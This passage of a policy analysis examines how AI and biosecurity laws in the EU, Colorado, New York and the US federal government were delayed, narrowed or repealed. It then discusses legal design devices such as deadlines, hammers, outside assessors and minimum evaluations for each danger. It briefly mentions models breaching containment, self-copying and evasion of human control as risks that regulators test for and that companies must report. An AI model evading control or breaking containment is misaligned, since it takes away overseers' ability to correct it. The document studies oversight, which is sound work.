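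The table gives the fate of the main provisions on 5 December 2026.

| Provision | Fate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU: assessing and reducing systemic risks | Probably operating in secret | The AI Office is questioning companies, but the public sees few of their answers |
| EU: reporting serious incidents | Operating, but disputed | OpenAI has filed at least one report, and the office is preparing cases |
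| EU: publishing summaries of training data | Operating | Many companies fell short, and the Commission wrote to them |
| California: publishing a safety framework | Operating | Outsiders can compare a framework with what the company does |
| California: reporting critical safety incidents | Operating in secret or unenforced | The reports are confidential, and the first public summary isn't out |
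| New York: all duties under the RAISE Act | Too early to say | The law applies from January 2027 |

The verdict on EU incident reports is the most likely to change. If the Commission decides that OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems incident but takes no further action, it will have left the duty unenforced in that case. If it decides that companies need not report incidents that occur during testing, it will have narrowed the duty for the models that are hardest to control.

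## Delay, amendment and repeal

Legislators can postpone, rewrite or repeal a legal duty before it applies. They do this openly, with a vote or a signature, so it isn't implementation drift. But slow implementation gives a law's opponents a respectable reason to reopen it. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the EU, Colorado, New York and the US federal government reopened AI measures that they had not finished implementing.

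### How one delay leads to another

Suppose a company would have to spend €1 million to prepare for a new AI law. If it waits and the law starts on time, fines, lost sales and rushed work will cost it €2 million. If it waits and legislators postpone the law, it pays nothing for now. Waiting therefore costs €2*p* million on average, where *p* is the chance that the law starts on time, so the company will prepare only if *p* is above one-half.

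Before any postponement, the company might put *p* at 80%. Waiting would cost €1.6 million on average, so the company prepares. After one postponement, it might put *p* at 40%, which lowers the average cost of waiting to €0.8 million and makes waiting cheaper than preparing. If most companies reason this way, they can truthfully tell legislators shortly before the new date that they aren't ready, which makes a second postponement more likely.

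A law that hasn't taken effect is also hard to defend, because companies can estimate what it will cost them but nobody can yet point to a person it has protected. A long postponement may span an election, after which the officials who finish the rules may answer to politicians who never wanted them.

Drift, such as an agency's failure to write guidance, can lead to a formal delay. The law has not changed, but a year later companies can correctly say that nobody has told them how to comply. If legislators respond by postponing the compliance date, the agency loses the deadline that might have made it finish the guidance.

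### The EU's high-risk rules

The AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards for them were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, stand-alone systems would have to comply six months after the Commission confirmed that standards, common specifications or guidelines were available. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, would have 12 months. Even without that confirmation, the rules would apply by 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and by 2 August 2028 for products.

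Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* reports that the European Parliament and the member states dropped the link and turned those final deadlines into fixed start dates. Under the Commission's version, the stand-alone rules would have started on 1 June 2027 if the standards had been ready on 1 December 2026. Under the adopted text, companies have until December 2027 however early the standards arrive. In return, they know the date, and a late standard alone cannot delay it.

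The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old start date, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

Civil-rights groups lost the most, because the stand-alone high-risk rules were delayed by 16 months. Those rules cover biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. If a biased hiring tool rejects someone in early 2027, she may still be able to sue under ordinary discrimination law, but the high-risk rules will not yet have required the toolmaker to check the tool for bias. Rights groups did gain new prohibitions on some uses of AI and a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, both listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

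The duties for general-purpose models, which include most of the Act's provisions relevant to catastrophic risk, kept their timetable. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the omnibus did not change the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers that day. The omnibus also expanded the office's enforcement role.

The difference probably has more to do with preparation than with the kind of harm. The code of practice for general-purpose models was ready, but the high-risk standards were not. The code's safety chapter also affects only a handful of companies, while the high-risk rules affect many employers, banks, schools and software firms, any of which can complain to a national government.

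### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to take steps to prevent their AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, health care, education and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite stating "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Attempts to amend it failed in 2025, but legislators delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

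Colorado replaced the law before that date. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between groups that wanted stronger consumer protection and companies that objected to the cost. Many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while it considered a legal challenge, and on 14 May Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

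The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the duty to assess a system's impact, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The remaining provisions mostly cover notice, documentation and consumer rights. For example, the old law would have required a company that used software to choose tenants to look for bias before anyone complained, but now the company mainly has to disclose that it uses the software, and a rejected tenant has to pursue any complaint herself.

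One addition favours rights groups. According to Holland & Knight (2026), companies can no longer use a contract to make someone else pay for their own discriminatory use of these tools. A vendor with a biased product therefore can't pass the cost of its own discrimination on to a small employer.

Colorado's legislators may also have left room for their new AI law to be narrowed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says that the new duties apply when a tool "materially influences" a decision about a consumer. Someone will have to decide how much influence is material. New York City's consumer department narrowed a very similar phrase in its rule on hiring tools. The Colorado law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

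Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored Colorado's 2024 law, also sponsored its replacement, and he told CBS News (2026) that the original "was pretty aggressive", so the change was not simply a victory for industry over the law's sponsors. Goodwin adds that the Trump administration was trying to override state AI laws at the time. It also mentions the EU's agreement to delay its own rules, but negotiators reached that agreement only in May 2026, too late to have had much effect on Colorado's bill.

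### New York's amendments

Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators promised to amend it. Her opening proposal was nearly identical to California's SB 53, and the two sides settled on that bill's text with a few changes to strengthen it, according to City & State New York (2025). The Senate passed the promised amendments in January 2026, the Assembly passed them in March, and Hochul signed them on 27 March (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026).

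Some well-known losses happened before the March changes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that legislators had removed whistleblower protection in an earlier amendment to the bill. The table separates those changes from the March ones, for which one source is AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

| Provision | Change | When |
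|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Removed | Before Hochul signed the Act |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Removed | Before Hochul signed the Act |
| Definition of a covered developer | Narrowed | March 2026 |
| Maximum fines | Lowered | March 2026 |
| Start of enforcement | Moved to 1 January 2027 | March 2026 |
| Safety plans and transparency reports | Kept | |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Kept | |
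| State oversight office, with fees from large developers | Added | March 2026 |

Since the Act mainly concerns catastrophic risk, people focused on that risk lost some of what they had won. As with SB 53, though, the assessment depends on the starting point. Within about three months, the law became weaker than the text Hochul signed in December, but legislators were doing what they had promised in the deal behind her signature.

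The case for changing the Act was that two large states should have roughly the same requirements, so that a developer could use much the same safety plan in both. Supporters of the change did not need to argue that the Act was impossible to follow. Similar requirements save companies effort without obviously harming the public, but they also allow a concession in one state to spread to another, as happened with California's high thresholds for reporting incidents.

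The new office may make up for much of the loss, because its officials' job will be to read what companies report.

### The reporting rule for large training runs

In October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department, through Executive Order 14110, to require companies to report on powerful models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent known developers a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024).

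Under the proposal, a company would have to notify BIS each quarter if it planned a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations in the next six months. The same would apply to anyone with a computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would take just under 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

A company that planned to start a large training run in September would have had to tell BIS by 15 April. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover the security of the model's weights and the results of tests on any finished model. BIS wanted to know whether such models could help people make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy themselves.

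Complying with the rule would have taken companies little time. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that averages about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

The Institute for Law & AI concluded from the public comments that companies were unlikely to challenge the proposed reporting rule in court, and expected the reporting duty to last unless the next administration scrapped it. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but never finalized.

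The rule was easy to abandon because it was still a proposal when the new administration took office, so officials could let it lapse by doing nothing. If BIS had finalized it, the administration would probably have needed another rulemaking to remove it, although officials could have stopped sending questions without going through that process.

No federal measure has replaced it. The president's 2026 order on frontier models relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. A House bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026), but it has not become law. BIS (2026) issued a rule about computing power in November 2026, but it concerns foreign users who reach restricted American chips through data centres in third countries. California and New York come closest to the old proposal, but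 the reports they require go to state officials.

### The screening of synthetic DNA

Executive Order 14110 also addressed the step between a design on a computer and a physical pathogen. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, who can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that the US government had recommended such screening since 2010, but compliance was voluntary.

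Under the order, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Federally funded life-science researchers would have to buy DNA, and machines that make it, only from suppliers that screened. Suppliers' duties began on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, President Trump signed an order that told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

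The government missed that deadline by 15 months. In a letter published by his office, Senator Ossoff noted that more than 400 days had passed and asked whether a new framework existed (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). For a year and a half, suppliers had only the framework that the government had promised to replace.

The new policy, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026, is stricter than the old one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes. Suppliers used to vouch for themselves, but NIST will now verify the screening tools and test both the tools and the suppliers. A DNA-making machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. Screeners will report suspicious orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. Researchers who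 break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, and a later president can revise it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays several scientists' reactions. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that suppliers need to screen only sequences of at least 50 base pairs, so an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different companies and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the many machines that laboratories already own. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

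Screening came back partly because companies and security officials both wanted it. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) attributes its return to bipartisan support on national-security grounds, industry support for legal requirements, and biosecurity incidents. Suppliers that already screen have a commercial reason to support legal requirements, because they compete with suppliers that avoid the cost. In June 2026, researchers, technologists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in a letter reported in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Two bipartisan bills in Congress would go further than the policy by also covering private customers.

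### Which provisions are exposed

The table gives the state of each provision on 5 December 2026.

| Provision | Who lost most | State when reopened | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | Civil-rights groups | Standards missing | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination | Civil-rights groups | Not yet in effect | Repealed |
| New York's duties on frontier models | People focused on catastrophic risk | Not yet in effect | Delayed to January 2027, with a narrower text |
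| Federal reports on large training runs | People focused on catastrophic risk | Rule not final | Repealed along with the order behind it |
| Federal DNA screening | People focused on catastrophic risk, for 18 months | In effect for nine days | Delayed, with a stricter version due in full by October 2027 |

These cases don't suggest that legislators single out catastrophe-relevant content for weakening. The EU postponed its rules on hiring tools while its duties on weapons and loss of control went ahead, and DNA screening came back stricter under the president who had revoked the original order.

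Cost to industry better explains what happened to the EU and Colorado laws, which would have applied to a great many companies. It doesn't explain what happened to the reporting rule, which would have taken each developer a few hundred hours a year. Trump revoked Biden's entire order at once, so the revocation is little evidence of what he thought of any one part. The later record is more informative. Suppliers and security officials were asking for DNA screening, whereas it seems that companies would tolerate the reporting rule but few needed it.

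All five provisions were unfinished or barely in effect when politicians reopened them. This is weaker evidence that unfinished provisions are easier to reopen than it seems, because almost every AI law is new and unfinished, so any sample of reopened laws would look like this. The EU offers a fairer comparison because the same legislators considered finished and unfinished parts of the same Act and postponed only the unfinished part. But that part also affected far more companies, so it is hard to tell whether they postponed it for that reason or because it was unfinished.

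### When postponement repairs a law

Supporters of the EU's delay say it makes the law workable. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, part of the aim was to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements applied. Suppose a small firm sells a tool for sorting job applications, and the law requires the tool to be suitably accurate. Without a standard, the firm has to guess at a method, and may have to pay for a second round of tests if the standard later requires a different one. Regulators in two countries could also judge the same tool differently. Most member states had no enforcer in place, so an August 2026 start might have caused confusion without achieving much.

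DNA screening is the best evidence for this defence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) argued that letting suppliers vouch for themselves had left dangerous gaps, and the new policy closes some of them. But officials could have made the same improvement while keeping the 2024 duties clearly in force until the replacement was ready.

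The defence doesn't apply to Colorado, where legislators removed the central duty instead of giving companies more time to meet it. They may have been right that the duty was too burdensome, but that is a reason to change what the law requires rather than when it takes effect.

The EU has kept the text of most of its high-risk duties, so the delay could still fix the law rather than weaken it. If the standards are ready by late 2027 and legislators still postpone the rules again, missing standards were not the main obstacle. If the standards are not ready, legislators will have to either apply the rules without them or grant a second delay, which some companies may already expect.

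## Design features that protect a weaker goal

Although legislators cannot stop their successors from repealing a law, they can make it harder for officials to neglect one of its goals without being noticed, and they can give the people who care about that goal some means of defending it. American lawmakers have tried most of the available methods in environmental, financial and food law.

### Choosing who gets heard

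When legislators know exactly what they want an agency to achieve, McCubbins and colleagues recommend writing it into the law. They add that this won't work when the best policy depends on specialist knowledge or when that knowledge keeps changing, as it does with AI. In those cases, legislators can design the agency's procedures so that the groups behind the law keep their influence.

One such procedure is assigning the burden of proof. When the article appeared in 1989, a drug company had to show that a product was safe before selling it, but regulators had to show that a chemical was dangerous before banning it. If nobody can tell whether an AI model would help someone make a pathogen, a rule like the one for drugs would keep the model off the market, while a rule like the one for chemicals would allow it. Legislators can also give an agency money to do its own research and to help poorly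 organised groups take part, so that it relies less on what companies tell it.

McCubbins and colleagues expected well-chosen procedures to keep an agency under the same pressures that legislators felt when they passed the law. One example is the EU's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission on the AI Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the forum's members elected two co-chairs, one from an AI company and one from the European arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology. The second post gives rights groups a formal position from which to object when officials neglect discrimination.

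There is little evidence that procedures reliably favour the intended group. In the study of Medicare fees, the agency listened more to the doctors who expected to lose. McCubbins and colleagues accept that policy will drift if a favoured group fades away, because politicians will no longer mind the drift. This makes procedures a poor safeguard against rare disasters, since public interest in pandemics can fade while the danger stays the same.

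### Naming the danger

Officials can more easily leave out a danger that the law lists only as an example. An agency can choose which risks to cover under the wording "risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons," but not under "each of the following risks." Under the EU's code of practice, companies must assess loss of control because it is one of four named risks, but they can argue that they need not assess discrimination as a systemic risk.

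Precise wording also makes a duty easier to enforce. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that American courts will order an agency to take a specific action that a statute requires, but dismiss lawsuits over matters left to the agency's discretion. A judge could do little to enforce a duty to "address AI risks" but might enforce a duty to complete four tests a year. That duty would not ensure that the tests were rigorous.

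### Deadlines and what happens after them

An agency can neglect a duty by putting it off indefinitely, so legislators often set a deadline. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in administrative law*, found that statutory deadlines make agencies act faster, but only modestly. Agencies with a deadline were also more likely to issue "interim final" rules, which depart from the usual notice and comment process. A weaker group can therefore lose its chance to be heard before a rule takes effect. A deadline also draws staff away from work that has none. If a law set a deadline for hacking tests but not for biological tests, the agency could neglect the biological tests even more.

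Agencies miss most statutory deadlines. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) cites Gersen and O'Connell's finding that agencies finished an average of 386 days late, and a government audit showing that the EPA had missed 256 of 338 deadlines under the Clean Air Act. Some rules never appear. The Dodd-Frank Act gave regulators nine months from July 2010 to write rules on bankers' pay, and they had still not finished in 2026.

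Congress is sometimes to blame when an agency misses a deadline. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (Mastrodimos, 2023) describes how Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years to process an application for a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, then repeatedly failed to fund the work. By 2012 the Energy Department had about $25 million left for a licensing process that it expected to cost $14 million a month.

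A statutory "hammer" is a rule written by Congress that takes effect automatically if an agency misses its deadline. Congress used one in a 1990 law on food labels. Magill (1995), in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, found that it pushed the Food and Drug Administration to settle key questions and considerably strengthened the agency's position against food companies and other parts of the executive branch.

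*Statutory Hammers* (Lipton, 2026) compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act. For mortgages, Congress wrote strict lending standards that would apply automatically unless a new consumer agency issued its own rules within 18 months of opening. This gave lenders good reason to help the agency write workable rules. They supplied data, the agency adjusted its limits on fees for small loans, and nobody sued. Mortgage industry groups later defended the rules before the Supreme Court.

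Congress told the Federal Reserve only to keep the debit card fees that merchants pay "reasonable and proportional" to costs. The Fed proposed a cap of 12 cents per payment, then set one of 21 cents plus a small percentage, and was still in court over it in 2026. Lipton argues that banks had nothing to lose by suing, because without the Fed's rule there would be no cap.

The comparison is suggestive, but the two cases differed in other ways. Lenders may have been unusually cooperative after a financial crisis that predatory lending had helped cause. Merchants who wanted a lower cap brought the first lawsuit over debit cards, so the banks' incentives can't explain that suit.

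Lipton recommends hammers for AI laws too. The EU's high-risk rules had something similar, a start date that didn't depend on the standards, until legislators postponed it. A hammer can overcome a slow agency or discourage a lawsuit, but the legislature can always remove it, and a harsh default gives companies more reason to ask for its removal.

Wu would instead reward agencies that issue rules on time by having courts review those rules less closely. This suits an understaffed agency that wants to do the job. Wu warns against it when Congress and the agency want very different things, which is when a weaker goal most needs protection.

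### A separate office and its own money

If an agency keeps moving staff from an unpopular goal to a popular one, legislators can give the unpopular goal its own office and a budget that the agency's head can't spend on other goals. Biber lists this among the main remedies for agencies with several goals but says it is often infeasible because the goals are too closely connected. Tests for biological weapons and for hacking, for instance, need access to the same AI models.

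A separate office is also easier to defund. Legislators who dislike tests for loss of control could cut the office's budget line and leave the testing duty in the statute. They could also add a rider, a clause in a spending bill that forbids an agency to spend money on a particular activity. If the same tests shared a budget with hacking tests, supporters of the hacking tests would have reason to resist a cut. A separate office therefore protects a goal from the agency's head but leaves it more exposed to legislators. The American testing body has so far had more trouble from the executive branch than from legislators, which is a reason to favour a separate office there.

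The source of the money may matter as much as the amount. Stuart Kasdin, who has studied how federal programmes survive, told the Niskanen Center that paying for a programme through the tax code or as an entitlement can help it last. Congress doesn't have to approve money for these programmes every year. New York's fees on large AI developers might give its new office some of the same protection.

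### Publication and outside assessors

A statutory duty to publish makes neglect easier to see, and it would have made the June 2026 halt on the US testing body's reports unlawful. The duty has to be specific, because an agency can satisfy a vague one by publishing a single total, such as "40 evaluations". The duty could require figures of little use to an attacker, such as the number of tests and staff for each danger. An agency may still ignore the duty, as the Forest Service did with much of the monitoring in its own plans.

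Outside assessors can catch mistakes that an agency doesn't want to look for. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that President Trump's June order lets the director of the NSA both set the standard for dangerous models and decide which models meet it. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check this work. These centres don't depend on developers' money, and government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, though the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the department.

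This plan would improve the tests for hacking much more than those for biological weapons or loss of control, because the order's benchmark covers only hacking. The assessors would also owe their position to the Defense Department, so they might share the security agencies' view of which dangers matter even if they were independent of the companies.

The federation published a broader plan in September, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). AI developers now test their own models or choose the firm that tests them, and a firm that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Under the plan, a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to companies and pay them from industry fees. The plan's weak point is that the fees would be optional, so a company could stop paying after a harsh audit.

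### The EU's panel of experts

The AI Act gives outside experts a formal way to warn of risks. The 60 members of its scientific panel serve renewable two-year terms and may not take instructions from anyone. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes two main powers. A simple majority of members can issue a "qualified alert" about a model that they suspect poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. One-third of members can authorise a request for the AI Office to demand information from a company.

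With all 60 seats filled, an alert needs 31 votes and a request for information needs 20. The lower threshold matters for dangers that few members study. If 25 members were worried about biological weapons and the rest were not persuaded, the 25 could still ask for a company's test results. But the AI Office can refuse the request. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so it doesn't have to.

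The panel also started late. In mid-2025 MLex reported that the Commission was relying on the panel's alerts to investigate companies from August, a year before the Commission gained its full powers. But it didn't appoint the panel's members until June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten months.

Since then the panel has mainly influenced enforcement by suggesting questions. It contributed to the AI Office's requests for OpenAI and Anthropic to report every instance of a model breaching containment and the changes each company made in response, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. In November it also discussed the scope of its early work on cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. That breadth could help keep biological weapons on the AI Office's agenda even though no accident has drawn attention to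 them.

Complaint and whistleblower channels give the same opportunity to people without a seat on any panel. McCubbins and colleagues call such arrangements "fire alarms", because politicians wait for reports from the people a law is meant to help instead of inspecting the agency themselves. Reports of biological risks will probably have to come from a developer's own staff, so a law that protects only a few employees leaves out most of the people who could make them.

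### A second agency with a right to object

Another way to protect a neglected goal is to have a different agency defend it. Biber distinguishes between agencies that act as lobbyists, whose comments on another agency's decisions can be ignored, and agencies that act as regulators, which can block those decisions. For example, federal agencies have to consult the US Fish and Wildlife Service to make sure their projects don't drive an endangered species to extinction, and private groups can sue to enforce this requirement.

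Biber thinks that a power to block decisions works better than a power to comment on them but has greater drawbacks. For example, the Fish and Wildlife Service's role leads to a lot of litigation, and the White House budget office, which reviews rules for their economic effects, depends on the president's time and attention.

The second agency may also cause new problems by obstructing another safeguard, such as a statutory deadline. In the 1980s the budget office delayed hazardous waste rules past deadlines set by Congress. A federal court ruled in 1986 that the office had no authority to delay future rules under the hazardous waste law beyond their statutory deadlines (digested in Environmental Law Reporter, 1986).

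The president's June 2026 order required the departments in charge to consult NIST but not to follow its advice, so NIST could only lobby them. A stronger order could let the health department object if a year passed without tests for biological weapons, and require a published answer within 30 days. The health department would need its own specialists to know when to object.

### Why some reforms last

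All these devices work only if somebody still cares enough to use them. In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik follows major American reforms, including tax reform, airline deregulation and emissions trading, after their enactment. Reforms for the general public are especially hard to sustain because no powerful group is behind them. According to Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008), most of the reforms in the book lost much of their force.

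Patashnik told the Niskanen Center in 2021 that reforms tend to last when they create groups with a stake in them, lead companies or consumers to make investments that are hard to reverse, and weaken their opponents. He cited research in which a federal programme had a 4% to 5% chance of being altered or ended in each of its first ten years. If those chances are independent from year to year, between a third and two-fifths of programmes will be altered or ended within their first decade, a period almost every AI law is still in.

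He also saw it as a warning sign when a policy imposes large losses on a few groups while spreading its benefits thinly. Mandatory tests for catastrophic risk closely fit this description.

Legislators can partly protect a weaker goal by creating a group that profits from the duty that serves it. Companies that have paid to screen DNA orders want their competitors to pay too, and accredited AI auditors would lobby to keep audits. But an auditor paid a fixed fee would rather run a quick standard test than spend months finding out whether a model would resist control, so the auditors might preserve the audit requirement while the audits became easier.

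### Drafting a clause for a testing body

A short clause can show how several of these devices work together. Suppose legislators create a public testing body with this sentence:

> The Director shall evaluate advanced AI models for risks to public safety, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control.

The body can complete 24 evaluations a year. A new director uses 22 of them to test for hacking, two for biological weapons and none for loss of control. This is legal because the risks listed after "such as" are only examples, and the director has evaluated models for risks to public safety. It is also hard to detect because the director doesn't have to publish these figures.

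The legislators could write this instead:

> (1) Each year the Director shall complete at least four evaluations of advanced AI models for each of these dangers: (a) help with cyberattacks; (b) help with biological or chemical weapons; (c) evasion of human control.
>
> (2) An evaluation counts towards only one danger, and only if an outside assessor certifies that it could have detected that danger.
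>
> (3) By 1 March the Director shall publish the number of evaluations, the staff and the spending for each danger in the previous year. The Director may withhold results and methods.
>
> (4) If the Director misses a minimum, an independent laboratory shall carry out the missing evaluations by 1 December, at the Director's expense.
>
> (5) The Director may add a danger by public notice, but may remove one only by a rule that follows public comment and takes effect a year later.

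The same director now breaks the law, because the March report shows 22, two and zero evaluations when the minimum is four for each danger. An outside laboratory then has to carry out the six missing evaluations. Anyone can see the breach without access to a classified result. Failing to publish the report is also a breach, and anyone can see that on 2 March.

Each change has a cost.

| Change | What it prevents | Cost |
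|---|---|---|
| A minimum for each danger | Officials dropping a danger | The body has less freedom in an emergency |
| One danger per evaluation | Officials relabelling a hacking test as a test for loss of control | The body gets less credit for tests that serve two purposes |
| Outside certification | Officials running feeble tests to reach the minimum | Fees, delay and a risk of leaks |
| Yearly figures | Officials hiding neglect | Attackers learn which danger gets the least attention |
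| Missing tests go to a laboratory | A breach without consequences | The laboratory needs money, and access that companies may refuse |
| A slow process for removing a danger | Officials rewriting the list quietly | The body may spend a year testing for something that no longer matters |

The first drawback is that the clause limits how evaluations can be divided. If a new model alarmed officials and they wanted to devote 20 of the 24 evaluations to hacking, the clause would allow only 16, and four useful tests would have to wait. If budget cuts left the body able to complete only ten evaluations, it could not meet the total minimum of 12, and Congress would have repeated its mistake at Yucca Mountain.

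The clause is designed to expose a breach, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. If a director refused to pay the laboratory, a court might order the payment because it is a specific duty, but only if someone with a right to sue brought the case.

### Objections to binding officials

The clause specifies which dangers to test for but not which methods to use. This is meant to limit the problem behind the most common objection to detailed law, which is that AI changes too fast for it. A list written today could omit the danger that worries people most in 2030, while officials keep running tests that have become pointless. People will probably still worry about biological weapons in ten years, but a particular test for them may be useless in one. The drawback of leaving out the methods is that the quality of the testing depends entirely on the outside assessor's judgement of what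 counts as a good test.

A design feature that protects one group's goal can also shut out another's. The clause doesn't mention discrimination, so a civil-rights group would have to compete for the 12 evaluations that remain after the three minimums. If legislators added discrimination and privacy on the same terms, only four would remain, and adding a sixth danger would use those up, leaving none for anything new. A larger budget would help, but supporters of a neglected goal can't count on getting one.

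Legislators can't settle this conflict through better wording, because they have to decide whose goals get a guarantee. Deciding may also lose them votes, since all four constituencies could support the vague first draft, but some would oppose the second once they saw its list.
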